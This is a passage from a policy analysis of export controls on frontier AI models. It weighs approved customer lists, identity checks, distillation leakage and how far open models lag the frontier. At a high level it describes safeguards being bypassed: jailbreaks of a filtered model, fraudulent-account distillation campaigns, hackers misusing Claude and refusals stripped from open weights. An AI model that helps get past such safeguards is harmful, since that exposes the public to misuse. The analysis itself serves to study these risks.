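The scheme also shows how much paperwork an approved list saves. In 2025 the committee removed three chip factories in China, belonging to Samsung, SK hynix and Intel's former Dalian business. In *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that the removal would add 1,000 licence applications a year. Samsung and SK hynix were not cut off, because they got annual licences a day before their old status expired, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. grants Samsung and SK hynix 2026 licenses for chipmaking tool shipments*. But the government can refuse an annual licence each year, so a company planning a factory would much rather have standing approval.

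Removal from an approved list also has a stronger effect for AI than for chipmaking equipment, because a bank that loses access to Mythos can no longer use the model, while a chip factory that loses its status keeps the machines it has already bought.

### Can a short list pay for a frontier model?

In the earlier break-even example, a lab needed $16.7 billion of sales in a year to recover the cost of a $10 billion model. If the lab can sell to fewer customers, each has to spend more on average to reach that total.

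Anthropic's five largest customers greatly affect this calculation. They supplied about a quarter of its $33.2 billion in revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so their spending came to roughly $11 billion at an annual rate. The last column below assumes that all five are on the list and keep spending at that rate.

| Customers on the list | Average spending needed per year | Average needed from the others if the five largest are on the list |
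|---|---|---|
| 150 | $111 million | $39 million |
| 200 | $84 million | $29 million |
| 1,000 | $16.7 million | $5.7 million |
| 11,900 | $1.4 million | $0.5 million |
| 100,000 | $167,000 | $56,000 |

Only about 250 of Anthropic's customers spend more than $10 million a year. About 1,000 were spending more than $1 million by early April, according to Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. So making a list of 150 customers pay looks hopeless without the five giants and very hard even with them. Mythos 5.2 currently costs $40 per million output tokens, so a customer would have to buy about 2.8 trillion output tokens to spend $111 million. A list of 1,000 might just pay if it included all the biggest customers. A list of all 11,900 customers who now spend at least $100,000 would pay comfortably, since they already spend an average of $2.2 million each.

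But the last column is probably too optimistic, because the biggest customers seem to be buying access for their own users. In 2025 two unnamed customers each supplied 12% of Anthropic's revenue, or about $550 million. QbitAI's *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (2026) repeats some investors' guess that these were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, coding tools that pass Claude on to their users. If that's right, the money ultimately came from a huge number of programmers, whom a strict list would have to vet or exclude. Both labs restrict this kind of resale in their cyber programmes. Anthropic, for example, doesn't yet accept applications for products that let an approved company's customers prompt the model.

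Choosing customers for security also conflicts with choosing them for revenue. Anthropic picked Glasswing members by how much damage an attack on them could do. A water utility may serve millions of people on a small software budget, while an advertising company may spend heavily on AI and have no importance to national security. A lab that needed revenue from its list would be under pressure to admit the advertising company.

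A lab can still afford to sell its best model only to an approved list if it has other things to sell. The best evidence is Anthropic's second quarter of 2026. The public could buy a Mythos-class model for less than four days of that quarter, yet Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% and it made its first operating profit. Customers were buying its older, weaker models instead. This worked while Anthropic's second-best models could compete with what its rivals were selling. If OpenAI or Google had put a model like Mythos on general sale in May, Anthropic would have had to drop the list or lose customers.

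### One model, two products

Since June, Anthropic has mostly avoided that choice by selling the same model in two forms. It sells Fable to everyone, with safeguards on cyber and biology work, and Mythos to vetted customers. The current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, follow the same arrangement, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

The lab trains the model once, and worldwide sales of Fable can pay for that training. Mythos revenue then only has to cover the extra cost of vetting and serving a small group, so the approved list can be as short as security requires. Anthropic has not tried to recover the training cost from customers on the list. It charged $10 per million input tokens for Mythos 5, the same as for Fable 5 and less than half the price of Mythos Preview, according to Yellow's *Anthropic Prices Claude Mythos 5 At $10 Per Million Tokens*.

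Most customers lose little. At launch, Fable 5's safeguards activated in fewer than 5% of sessions. If those sessions brought in no money, and were otherwise worth as much as the average session, Anthropic would lose less than 5% of its Fable revenue, compared with about a third of its total revenue if it sold only in the United States. The true loss could be smaller, since blocked requests go to another Claude model and the customer still pays. It could be larger, because security work may use more computing than the average session and an annoyed customer may take all its work elsewhere. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, so a scientist outside the sensitive fields would hardly notice the difference.

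The weakness is that the dangerous abilities are now behind a filter that anyone can attack. An outsider who wanted to misuse Mythos Preview had to get hold of a member's account, whereas misusing Fable takes a subscription and a working jailbreak. If the filter fails badly, the lab's care in choosing its list no longer matters, because any subscriber can use the restricted abilities.

Anthropic acknowledged on 2 June that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release. It released Fable 5 a week later. Perhaps the work was nearly finished, and Anthropic did deliberately make the filter conservative, but officials were understandably nervous when Amazon found a bypass that same week. The later dispute over how serious the bypass was is really about whether the split product can be trusted.

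A lab can also sell the model's work without selling access to the model. In August Anthropic let companies on its Enterprise plans run Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a tool that scans their code and suggests patches, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Approved security firms can also use Claude on a client's systems and hand over a finished report. The client never prompts the model, so the client has far less opportunity to jailbreak it. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that OpenAI similarly lets vetted security vendors build GPT-5.5 with fewer restrictions into their services. These arrangements seem to offer many of the benefits of an approved list at much lower risk, though they suit routine jobs such as scanning better than open-ended research.

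### Who picks the winners?

After the government's list came out in June, John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, complained that "No one knows how these companies are picked and why everyone else is excluded." He said this put too much power in the government's hands, according to Hiru News' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to trusted US organizations*.

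Leaving the choice to labs does not remove the problem. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks got it at launch, which may have given them an advantage over every security company that didn't. Amazon and Google, also launch partners, own shares in Anthropic and supply its computing power. They had a strong claim to early access because so much of the world runs on their software, but a rival could reasonably ask whether anyone outside Anthropic had checked that claim.

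Published criteria such as Anthropic's application rules are a real improvement on private invitations, but they still leave plenty of discretion. OpenAI considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which could justify almost any decision. The validated end user scheme is better in this respect, because the regulations name each member and several departments have to agree on it. For AI, publishing the names would tell attackers whose accounts to steal. A lab could instead publish how many applicants of each kind it accepts and refuses, and let someone outside the company hear appeals. At present, Anthropic tells rejected applicants that they can apply again after seven days.

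### Small firms and poorer countries

A list of 200 organisations in about 15 countries leaves out nearly everyone. The best defence of the list is that its members often repair software that other people use. When Mozilla fixes Firefox, a school in Malawi gets the same update as a bank in New York. Anthropic chose many of the members it added in June for this reason, and it later offered $35 million in credits for securing open-source software.

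That reply works for shared software but not for the program that a hospital in Nairobi had written for itself. Nobody on the list is responsible for that program, and an attacker with a similar model could find its flaws as easily as anyone else's. The hospital's staff could apply for Defense Access, which doesn't require a famous employer, but they would still have to pay for a Claude plan, pass the identity checks and be in a country where Anthropic sells. An honest company may also be marked down because its government could force it to share access, which the company can't control.

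Small security firms face a milder version of this problem. Anthropic accepts alternative evidence from them, but a two-person start-up without certificates or past clients can't get Red Team Access, and may struggle to win clients without it. By the time it qualifies, large competitors will have been using the model for months.

### How long can a customer wait?

Because models lead so briefly, slow approval hurts customers as well as the lab. ENISA's fifteen-week wait would use up more than half of a six-month lead. A company facing the same wait might buy from a competing lab.

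The labs match the length of the check to the risk. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days, and a firm waiting for a higher tier can use a lower one in the meantime if it qualifies. But Anthropic warns that reviews for Red Team Access are taking longer than the two-week target because of high demand. Approving an organisation once for several models, as the validated end user scheme does for several shipments, would save more time than speeding up each review.

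A two-day decision leaves little time to check anything beyond documents and the applicant's promises. That may be enough for someone who wants to analyse malware. But an approved list long enough to pay for a frontier model would require such decisions about many thousands of customers, some of whom would lie about who they are.

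## Can a provider tell who is using its model?

An export rule can depend on where a person is, which country they are a citizen of, or who owns the company they work for. These often involve different countries, as with a Chinese postgraduate on a student visa in Boston or an American consultant living in Shanghai. The June 2026 order went by nationality, so it barred the student and allowed the consultant. Anthropic's policy goes by location and ownership, so on paper it does the reverse. Both rules would bar a software company in Singapore with only Singaporean staff if its owner were in Beijing.

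A provider needs different records for each fact, and none of them is fully reliable:

| Fact | Records that bear on it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Internet address, billing address, phone number | The connection or the bill may come from somewhere other than the user's desk |
| Nationality | Passport, national identity card | Most customers have never shown one, and a dual citizen can choose which to show |
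| Ownership | Company registers, shareholder filings | Many registers name only the immediate owner, and shares change hands |

Even a careful identity check can fail to show whether a user is a foreign person under American export rules. Anthropic began asking some users for identity documents in April 2026, and TechRadar reports that it accepts a passport or driving licence. An ordinary American driving licence shows the holder's name and address, but not their citizenship. A foreign passport isn't enough either, because the rules don't treat permanent residents as foreign persons, so the provider would also have to see the holder's residence card.

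Ownership can be even harder to determine. Suppose a Chinese group owns 60% of a holding company in Dubai, which owns 60% of a firm in London. The group's share of the London firm is 36% (0.6 × 0.6), yet the group controls the holding company, which controls the firm. A majority-ownership rule would cover the firm if the rule counts control but not if it counts shares, and the provider has to trace the whole chain to apply either test.

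Anthropic had less than five hours between receiving Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter and the shutdown. In its statement that evening, Anthropic said only that it was cutting everyone off "to ensure compliance". According to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive*, the company said it could not apply a nationality rule reliably in real time. This is plausible, because Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to "hundreds of millions of people", and checking even 100 million passports at a million a day would take more than three months. It could have asked users about their citizenship at login that night, but unverified answers would have given little protection to a company threatened with criminal charges.

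### One request, four routes

Suppose a Brazilian analyst on a work visa at an American insurer's Chicago office asks Claude about a claim. How the insurer bought the model determines who would have to check her nationality.

If the insurer has an account with Anthropic, Anthropic knows the company and probably the analyst's work email, but not her citizenship. The insurer can find that out more easily, since American employers have to inspect documents showing that new staff are allowed to work. So the insurer would have to decide which employees could use the model and vouch for them. If the analyst had opened a personal account instead, Anthropic would have to check her citizenship itself.

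The insurer might buy Claude through a cloud company. According to 龙 (2026) in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, 47% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, about $2.16 billion, came through Amazon and Google, up from 11% in 2023. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026), 48% of revenue in the first half of 2026, about $7.8 billion, came through cloud marketplaces.

The cloud companies collect payment from many of these customers, so they have the billing records and are well placed to check who the customers are. They also keep about 16 cents of each dollar, which could help pay for the checks. But Anthropic books the full price as its own revenue, reasoning that it sets the price and is responsible for the service. A regulator might well hold it responsible for the customers too. Anthropic would then need customer details from the cloud companies, which sell competing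 models and may not want to share them.

The insurer might also buy claims software from a vendor that has built Claude into its product. Anthropic sees requests from the vendor's account and may never learn the insurer's name, while the analyst may not know she is using Claude. To identify her, the vendor would have to ask the insurer who is using the software, and the insurer would have to ask the analyst. If Anthropic, the vendor and the insurer each independently did their part correctly 95% of the time, the check would succeed only about 86% of the time (0.95³).

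Finally, an automated agent might send the request when a new claim comes in, without anyone typing it. Someone then has to decide whose nationality counts: that of the engineer who built the agent, the analyst who reads its summary, or the claimant whose letter triggered it. It's hard to find an answer in export rules written for people reading technical documents.

Some customers combine these routes. Anthropic says the Indian company Tata Consultancy Services is providing Claude to 50,000 of its employees in 56 countries and building Claude-based products for banks, hospitals and public bodies. Under a rule like the one of June 2026, an American bank that bought such a product could lose access even if all its staff were American, because its supplier is foreign.

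A check on the account holder also fails when someone else gains access to the account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole an API key, the code that identifies a customer's software to the provider, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Their requests appeared to come from a legitimate customer.

### Duties for ordinary businesses

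A nationality rule would require every business customer to do some of the work of an export compliance department. In June, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every internal tool, coding system and outside product that could call either restricted model. The companies then had to work out which staff and contractors had access to the model, block or reroute the connection, and record when access ended and which model replaced the restricted one.

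Some companies may not have known they were affected. A system that automatically adopts the latest model could have moved to Fable 5 on 9 June and come under export controls on 12 June without anyone at the company making a decision. Before rerouting requests to an older model, a regulated business may have to test that model or check its promises to customers. A multinational with a legal department can handle this, but a small firm with a dozen AI tools would probably have to trust its vendors.

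### Catching 950 users and flagging 9,990

Suppose a provider screens one million users, 0.1% of whom are barred, with a check that catches 95% of the barred users and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 barred users | 950 | 50 |
| 999,000 lawful users | 9,990 | 989,010 |

Only 8.7% of the people the check flags are actually barred (950 ÷ 10,940), even though the check sounds accurate. There are so many more lawful users than barred ones that the 1% of lawful users flagged by mistake outnumber the barred users it catches. A provider that closed every flagged account would lose more than ten lawful customers for each barred user it removed.

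The provider could check the flagged users again. If the second check were as accurate as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would clear all but about 100 of the lawful users, and about 90% of those still flagged would be barred. But it would wrongly clear about 48 barred users, raising the number missed from 50 to about 98. At half an hour per case, the second round would take 5,470 hours, roughly a year's work for three people. The assumption that mistakes are independent is also optimistic, because a forged document that fools one examiner may well fool the next.

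These numbers are for a narrow ban. If a broader rule based on nationality barred 600,000 of the million users, the same check would wrongly flag 4,000 people and miss 30,000. Most of those 30,000 would be harmless, but serving any of them could put the provider in breach. The provider's main worry therefore shifts from false alarms to missed users as a ban gets broader.

### How much gets through existing bans?

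The best evidence on leakage comes from distillation, because copying a model takes a great many requests and leaves a visible trail. Anthropic made three large disclosures in 2026:

| Disclosed | Attributed to | Fraudulent accounts | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | About 24,000 | Over 16 million |
| June, covering April to June | Alibaba | About 25,000 | Nearly 29 million |
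| September, covering May to July | Alibaba | Over 3,500 | Over 151 million |

The first row comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which attributes about 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax. The June figures, which Anthropic had sent to US senators, come from Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026). The September figures come from Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The two Alibaba rows cover overlapping months, so they can't simply be added. Сизов's *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek* (2026) gives a total of nearly 200 million exchanges for the five campaigns in the September report.

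According to Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' answers.

The number of fraudulent accounts is a poor guide to how much data leaks. The accounts in the February disclosure averaged about 670 exchanges each over their entire campaigns. At the peak of Alibaba's campaign, when traffic reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day, accounts averaged about 850 exchanges each in a single day. A provider could close most of its fraudulent accounts and still lose most of the data through the few that remained.

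Tighter checks did not clearly reduce copying. In February Anthropic said it had strengthened verification for the kinds of account that copiers most often exploited, and in April it introduced identity document checks. The largest campaign it has reported began after both changes. Better detection may explain part of the increase, and the volume might have been even higher without the checks.

Much smaller leaks may matter more for security. Chinese military researchers used Claude to write 16 tools for suppressing air defences, aimed at Taiwan, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude*. Anthropic also found that a group whose methods resembled those of Russian state hackers had used Claude against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Export controls are meant to stop users like these,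 who got past an existing ban.

The strongest models seem to have been misused less. Between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic found only one case of misuse involving Fable or a Mythos-class model, and that was distillation. This is encouraging for approved lists, but those models had been available for less time, Mythos had far fewer users, and Anthropic could count only the misuse it noticed.

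### What did the copying transfer?

In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of copying US models. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' AI development and said it had significantly shortened their timelines and cut their costs. They said DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million was misleading because it left out the cost of the copied data. They also said Moonshot had taken a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi-K3.

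The agencies inferred the importance of copying from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. A company that runs such campaigns presumably values the data, but this doesn't show how much the data improved its models. Measuring that would require comparing each model with the same model trained without the copied answers. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the agencies nor Anthropic quantified distillation's role in China's wider AI sector.

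At least one detail in the advisory looks wrong. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Perhaps the agencies gave the wrong end date. The error is a reason not to rely too heavily on the advisory's details, but it doesn't undermine the main accusation.

Anthropic argues that copying makes Chinese labs look more independent of American technology than they are, and that copying on this scale requires advanced chips. The company supports chip controls and competes with the labs it accuses, so it has an interest in these conclusions. Still, it is hard to dismiss Anthropic's observation that, during its campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Copying probably saved these companies time and money, though nobody has shown publicly whether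 it saved weeks or years.

### Passports, privacy and lost customers

Privacy law also constrains stricter identity checks. According to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*, Anthropic's checks can apply to free and paid consumer accounts, and its contractor Persona makes templates of users' faces, which count as biometric data. Anthropic says that Persona, rather than Anthropic, holds the documents and selfies, while Anthropic decides how they may be used and for how long. European law usually requires explicit consent or another specific justification for using biometric data to identify people. Illinois lets residents sue companies that collect face templates without written consent. A store of passport images and face data would also be an attractive target for thieves.

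Sorting people by nationality creates other legal problems. EU law generally forbids sellers of online services to treat customers differently based on nationality or country of residence within the EU, and the exceptions cover restrictions in European law, not American law. The Diffusion Rule's list of eighteen partners included Germany but not Poland. A lab that used the same list to decide who could buy hosted access might be unable to comply with both American and EU law.

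American employers have to be careful too. General Motors agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department found that it had unlawfully demanded documents from permanent residents as part of its export checks. An insurer could make the same mistake if it hurriedly asked its staff for passports before letting them use a chatbot.

Zhou notes that since April 2025 a Justice Department rule has limited which sensitive data American companies may give to partners, suppliers and employees with certain links to China. Anthropic may therefore have to look into some of these links even without a new rule, which would make an ownership rule cheaper for it to apply than a nationality rule.

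For consumer accounts, the largest cost of identity checks could be the loss of honest customers. Suppose that a check costs $2 and that 5% of Anthropic's 40 million smaller customers leave rather than show a passport. The checks would cost $80 million. At an average of $230 per departing customer, Anthropic would also lose about $460 million in sales, or about 1.3% of its revenue. Both assumptions are guesses, and the loss would be greater if rival chatbots didn't ask for documents. But Anthropic would lose far more, a third of its revenue, by selling only in the United States. If checks let a government choose a narrow rule over a broad one, a lab should be willing to pay for them.

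### What banks achieve

Banks have checked their customers' identities for decades, with legal powers and duties that AI providers lack. An American bank must collect a customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number, and if the customer is a company, it must generally identify anyone who owns 25% or more. Yet the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize or freeze less than 1% of the criminal money that passes through the financial system. In 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to American charges and agreed to pay about $3 billion, after leaving most of its transactions unmonitored for years.

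The seizure rate understates what the checks achieve, because it doesn't count criminals who gave up or had to pay someone to hide their money. But it suggests that AI providers should expect to slow down organised evaders rather than stop them.

In some ways a provider is worse placed than a bank. Every bank has to ask similar questions, so a customer rejected by one can't easily open an account at another, whereas a rejected Claude user may find an AI company that never asks. A bank can also freeze money still in an account, but a provider can't take back an answer. But the provider can read every request, while a bank usually sees only the amount and the recipient and has to guess what the payment was for.

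### Is a leaky check worth having?

An imperfect check can still help a great deal against large-scale copying, though not mainly by making it more expensive. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges had produced 1,000 tokens, the answers would have cost about $6 million at Mythos 5.2's current price of $40 per million tokens. Long inputs could multiply that several times, but the total would still be far less than the billions of dollars of research a company would be trying to avoid.

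Limits on volume are more promising. Suppose unverified accounts could send at most 100 requests a day. Reaching 3 million a day would then take 30,000 accounts instead of about 3,500. If the provider also required an identity document and a live face check before opening each account, the copier would have to recruit or impersonate 30,000 people. A large company might manage it, but more slowly, and with many more chances for someone to make a mistake or reveal the scheme. Lawful customers who need more than 100 requests a day could verify themselves once to exceed the limit.

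The three agencies also advised labs to alter their answers subtly when they suspect copying, so that the data is less useful. This seems riskier than a usage limit, which customers would at least notice. In the screening example, 950 barred users would get worse answers, but so would 9,990 lawful ones, who would have no reason to appeal because they wouldn't know. A programmer could spend days looking for a bug that the provider had introduced on purpose.

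Identity checks do much less against someone who needs only a few conversations. An attacker planning a biological weapon, or a military engineer with a difficult calculation, can work through a single borrowed account. Such a person could easily be among the 50 whom the check misses, because they have more reason than most to hide their identity carefully. The provider then has to rely mostly on the model to refuse dangerous requests and on staff to notice suspicious patterns. A verified name may still give investigators a lead afterwards.

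## Where do customers go when they are cut off?

Customers who can't buy one model will look for another, which is the basis of critics' main argument against export restrictions. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that foreign customers learned from the June order that depending on American AI is itself a risk, and that the most available alternatives are Chinese and open. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank, told Axios that every export control encourages alternative suppliers. He thought that customers who fear another cut-off have a strong reason to prefer open models.

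The argument depends on the restricted model's lead, meaning the number of months until an unrestricted model matches it. A restriction on a single model stops having an effect when that lead runs out. But if the lab keeps releasing better models and the government restricts each of them, excluded customers stay behind for as long as the lab keeps its lead. With a six-month lead, a French company would be using in December roughly what its American competitor had in June. The delay matters more to the company the faster models improve, and it will matter a great deal if they improve as fast as they did in 2026.

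### How long is the lead?

Most estimates compare closed American models with open-weight ones, which are now mostly Chinese. The research group behind Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* combines many benchmarks into one index. Two government bodies have run their own tests. The American one published CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), on a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. Britain's AI Security Institute published AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

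| Who measured | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed models, overall | 4 months on average since January |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, overall | 7 months on average since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber | About 4 months |
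| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6 to 7 months |

Half a year is a reasonable estimate of how far open models lag behind the leading closed ones, both overall and on cyber tasks, but the measured lag depends on the test. *How far behind are open models* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train for tests they can see, so public benchmarks probably understate the lag.

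CAISI's scores show a similar pattern. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Claude Mythos Preview 92.9%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in a different programming language, they scored 41.7% and 80.1%. The gap is smaller on GPQA Diamond partly because that test has become too easy to separate good models. PortBench is more relevant to a company choosing a model for programming.

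These estimates also cover only past releases. A four-month lag means that GLM-5.2 matched a model released four months before it, not that an open model will match today's best model four months from now. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from a widely used index of general ability. In June GLM-5.2 scored 51, level with an OpenAI model that was 3.4 months old. Claude Fable 5 scored 60, and nobody could yet know how long an open model would take to reach that score.

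The cyber estimates have the same problem. According to AISI, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had ever seen, both in April 2026, but its results don't predict whether open models will make similar jumps. Six months later, open models apparently hadn't done so. Epoch put GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in mid-August, level with closed models from six or seven months earlier. If Epoch counted from the announcement, those closed models date from January or February, before Mythos Preview existed.

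Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, came third on the general index, behind only Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind at hacking. The assessment tested models on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The best American models took full control of the target in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

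It's unclear whether the lead is growing or shrinking. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, and its later figure of four to seven months suggests that open models were catching up. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, saw the gap in scores fall from 9% in May to 6% in June. By late November, Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reported that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind. These sources use different methods, and a gap in scores can't be converted into months, so they don't show that the trend reversed. They do suggest that a government shouldn't write a long-lasting rule that only makes sense at one size of lead.

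### Close enough for what?

A substitute only has to be good enough for the work the customer wants done. In Z.ai's own tests, reported in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 scored about the same as Mythos 5 at finding known vulnerabilities (84.5% to 83.8%) but well below it at building working attacks from vulnerabilities (54.4% to 78.0%). In a six-hour trial, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-building tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247. If those figures are right, a company that only wanted to scan its code for flaws had a full substitute in August, two months after Mythos 5 came out.

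For an attacker, a weaker model that helps may be more useful than a stronger one that usually won't. Fable's safeguards are supposed to stop it from helping with cyberattacks, whereas GLM-5.2 never refused any of CAISI's ten exploit-building tasks. GLM-5.2 did refuse most openly malicious requests, but anyone who runs the weights can remove those refusals.

The weaker models can already do damage. Software makers often publish a security fix before the update reaches users, and Epoch found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that an automated attack on Taiwan's government used open-source AI agents. For preventing misuse, the important date is therefore when some open model becomes dangerous, which can be long before it matches the frontier.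 Restricting the best American model still denies attackers the capabilities that open models lack.

### Did the June order create its own competitors?

Graylin and Rosenwasser describe three launches that followed the order of 12 June. Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 the next day, under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it. A day later the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model built on Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models. Then the Tokyo company Sakana AI launched Fugu Ultra. "None of this was coincidence," they write, calling all three launches responses to American policy.

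The release dates suggest that GLM-5.2 was already in development before the latest restrictions. Z.ai released GLM-5 on 11 February and GLM-5.1 55 days later, on 7 April. It announced GLM-5.2 67 days after that, and CAISI dates the release of the weights to 16 June. A new version was due around then, and Z.ai could not have trained and tested it overnight. Z.ai might have moved the announcement by a few days in response to the restrictions. It could also have quickly written the slogan quoted in SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*, which promises "no regional limits, technical access without borders". But the slogan could have been aimed at Anthropic's older ban on Chinese-owned customers.

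There is less evidence about Rio's model. Adapting an existing model is much faster than training a new one, but two days would be very short even for testing and publishing the result, so the city had presumably started earlier. Graylin and Rosenwasser seem to infer the city's motive from the timing.

Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu* advertises "frontier capability without the risk of export controls" and cites the controls on Fable and Mythos as a reason to buy. But Sakana had already tested the product with close to 500 users in a trial that, according to Noqta, began on 25 April, seven weeks before the order.

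Sakana's Fugu, a model that divides a job among other companies' models and combines their answers, may protect customers less than promised. According to Pokee AI's *Sakana AI Ships Fugu, an Orchestration Model That Claims Fable 5 Performance*, it used GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8, all American. If the US government restricted one of them, Fugu could send the work to the others, so it does protect customers against losing a single supplier. It would offer little protection against a rule covering every American frontier model, at least until Sakana adds the open models it says it plans to use.

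The Next Web's *A Tokyo startup and a Beijing security firm just launched AI tools* (2026) describes a fourth product from the same weeks, a tool from the Chinese firm 360 Security that the company says rivals Mythos at finding vulnerabilities. The order seems to have changed how these companies sold their products much more than what they built.

The best substitutes for Fable in June were American. The order left GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 on sale around the world, and they scored 78.0% and 60.7% on PortBench, against 41.7% for GLM-5.2. A customer who needed a strong programming model could go to OpenAI. The episode is therefore weak evidence about the effects of a rule covering every leading American lab. Such a rule would send customers to Chinese models or to older American ones, if those stayed on sale.

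### What does OpenRouter measure?

Usage data from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers use many companies' models through one account, offer one measure of substitution. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models had less than 2% of its traffic in late 2024 and roughly 61% of usage among its top models in 2026.

OpenRouter's data cover only the requests that pass through it. They leave out people using the ChatGPT or Gemini apps, companies that buy directly from a lab, and sales through Amazon's and Google's clouds, which bring in almost half of Anthropic's revenue. They also omit anyone who runs an open model on their own machines, including some users of Chinese models. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who want to compare models and switch between them easily, and they are likely to be unusually sensitive to price.

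The figure also measures tokens rather than spending. AISI estimated that a run of 100 million tokens cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. If all the Chinese traffic cost as much as GLM-5.2 and all the rest cost as much as Opus, the Chinese models' 61% of tokens would make up about 46% of spending. At DeepSeek's price, they would make up about 2%. The first result would worry a lab that has to pay for data centres much more than the second would.

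The timing is also a problem. Graylin and Rosenwasser published their figure on 1 July 2026, less than three weeks after the order. The rise began in late 2024, so most of it must have happened before the order. The figure shows that many developers find Chinese models good enough for much of their work, but not that they switched because of the restriction.

Price explains much of the switching that companies have talked about. *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the start-up Lindy moved all its traffic to DeepSeek to save money, and that Coinbase and Shopify use Qwen, Kimi and GLM models partly for the same reason. All three companies are North American. In AISI's tests, tasks that both models could always complete cost $15.17 each with Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2. A customer with similar tasks has a reason to switch whether or not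 the government restricts access.

There is very little public evidence of lasting switching after July. Anthropic's rapid growth in the third quarter rules out a mass departure, but new sales elsewhere could easily hide the loss of some foreign customers. A good test would compare how much foreign and American customers spent before and after June. Price cuts and new models affect both groups, but foreign customers have more reason to fear another order. Slower growth in their spending than in American customers' since June would be decent evidence that the order drove them away. The labs have the data but haven't published it.

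Even that test would miss customers who stay but prepare to leave. A bank might keep paying for Claude while checking that its software also works with an open-weight model. The lab would lose nothing at first, but the bank could switch within a day at the next scare. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Palantir, an American defence contractor, has advised its customers around the world to use open-weight models so that they can "control their fate". Palantir sells software that works with such models, so the advice also suits its business.

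### Can a country build its own?

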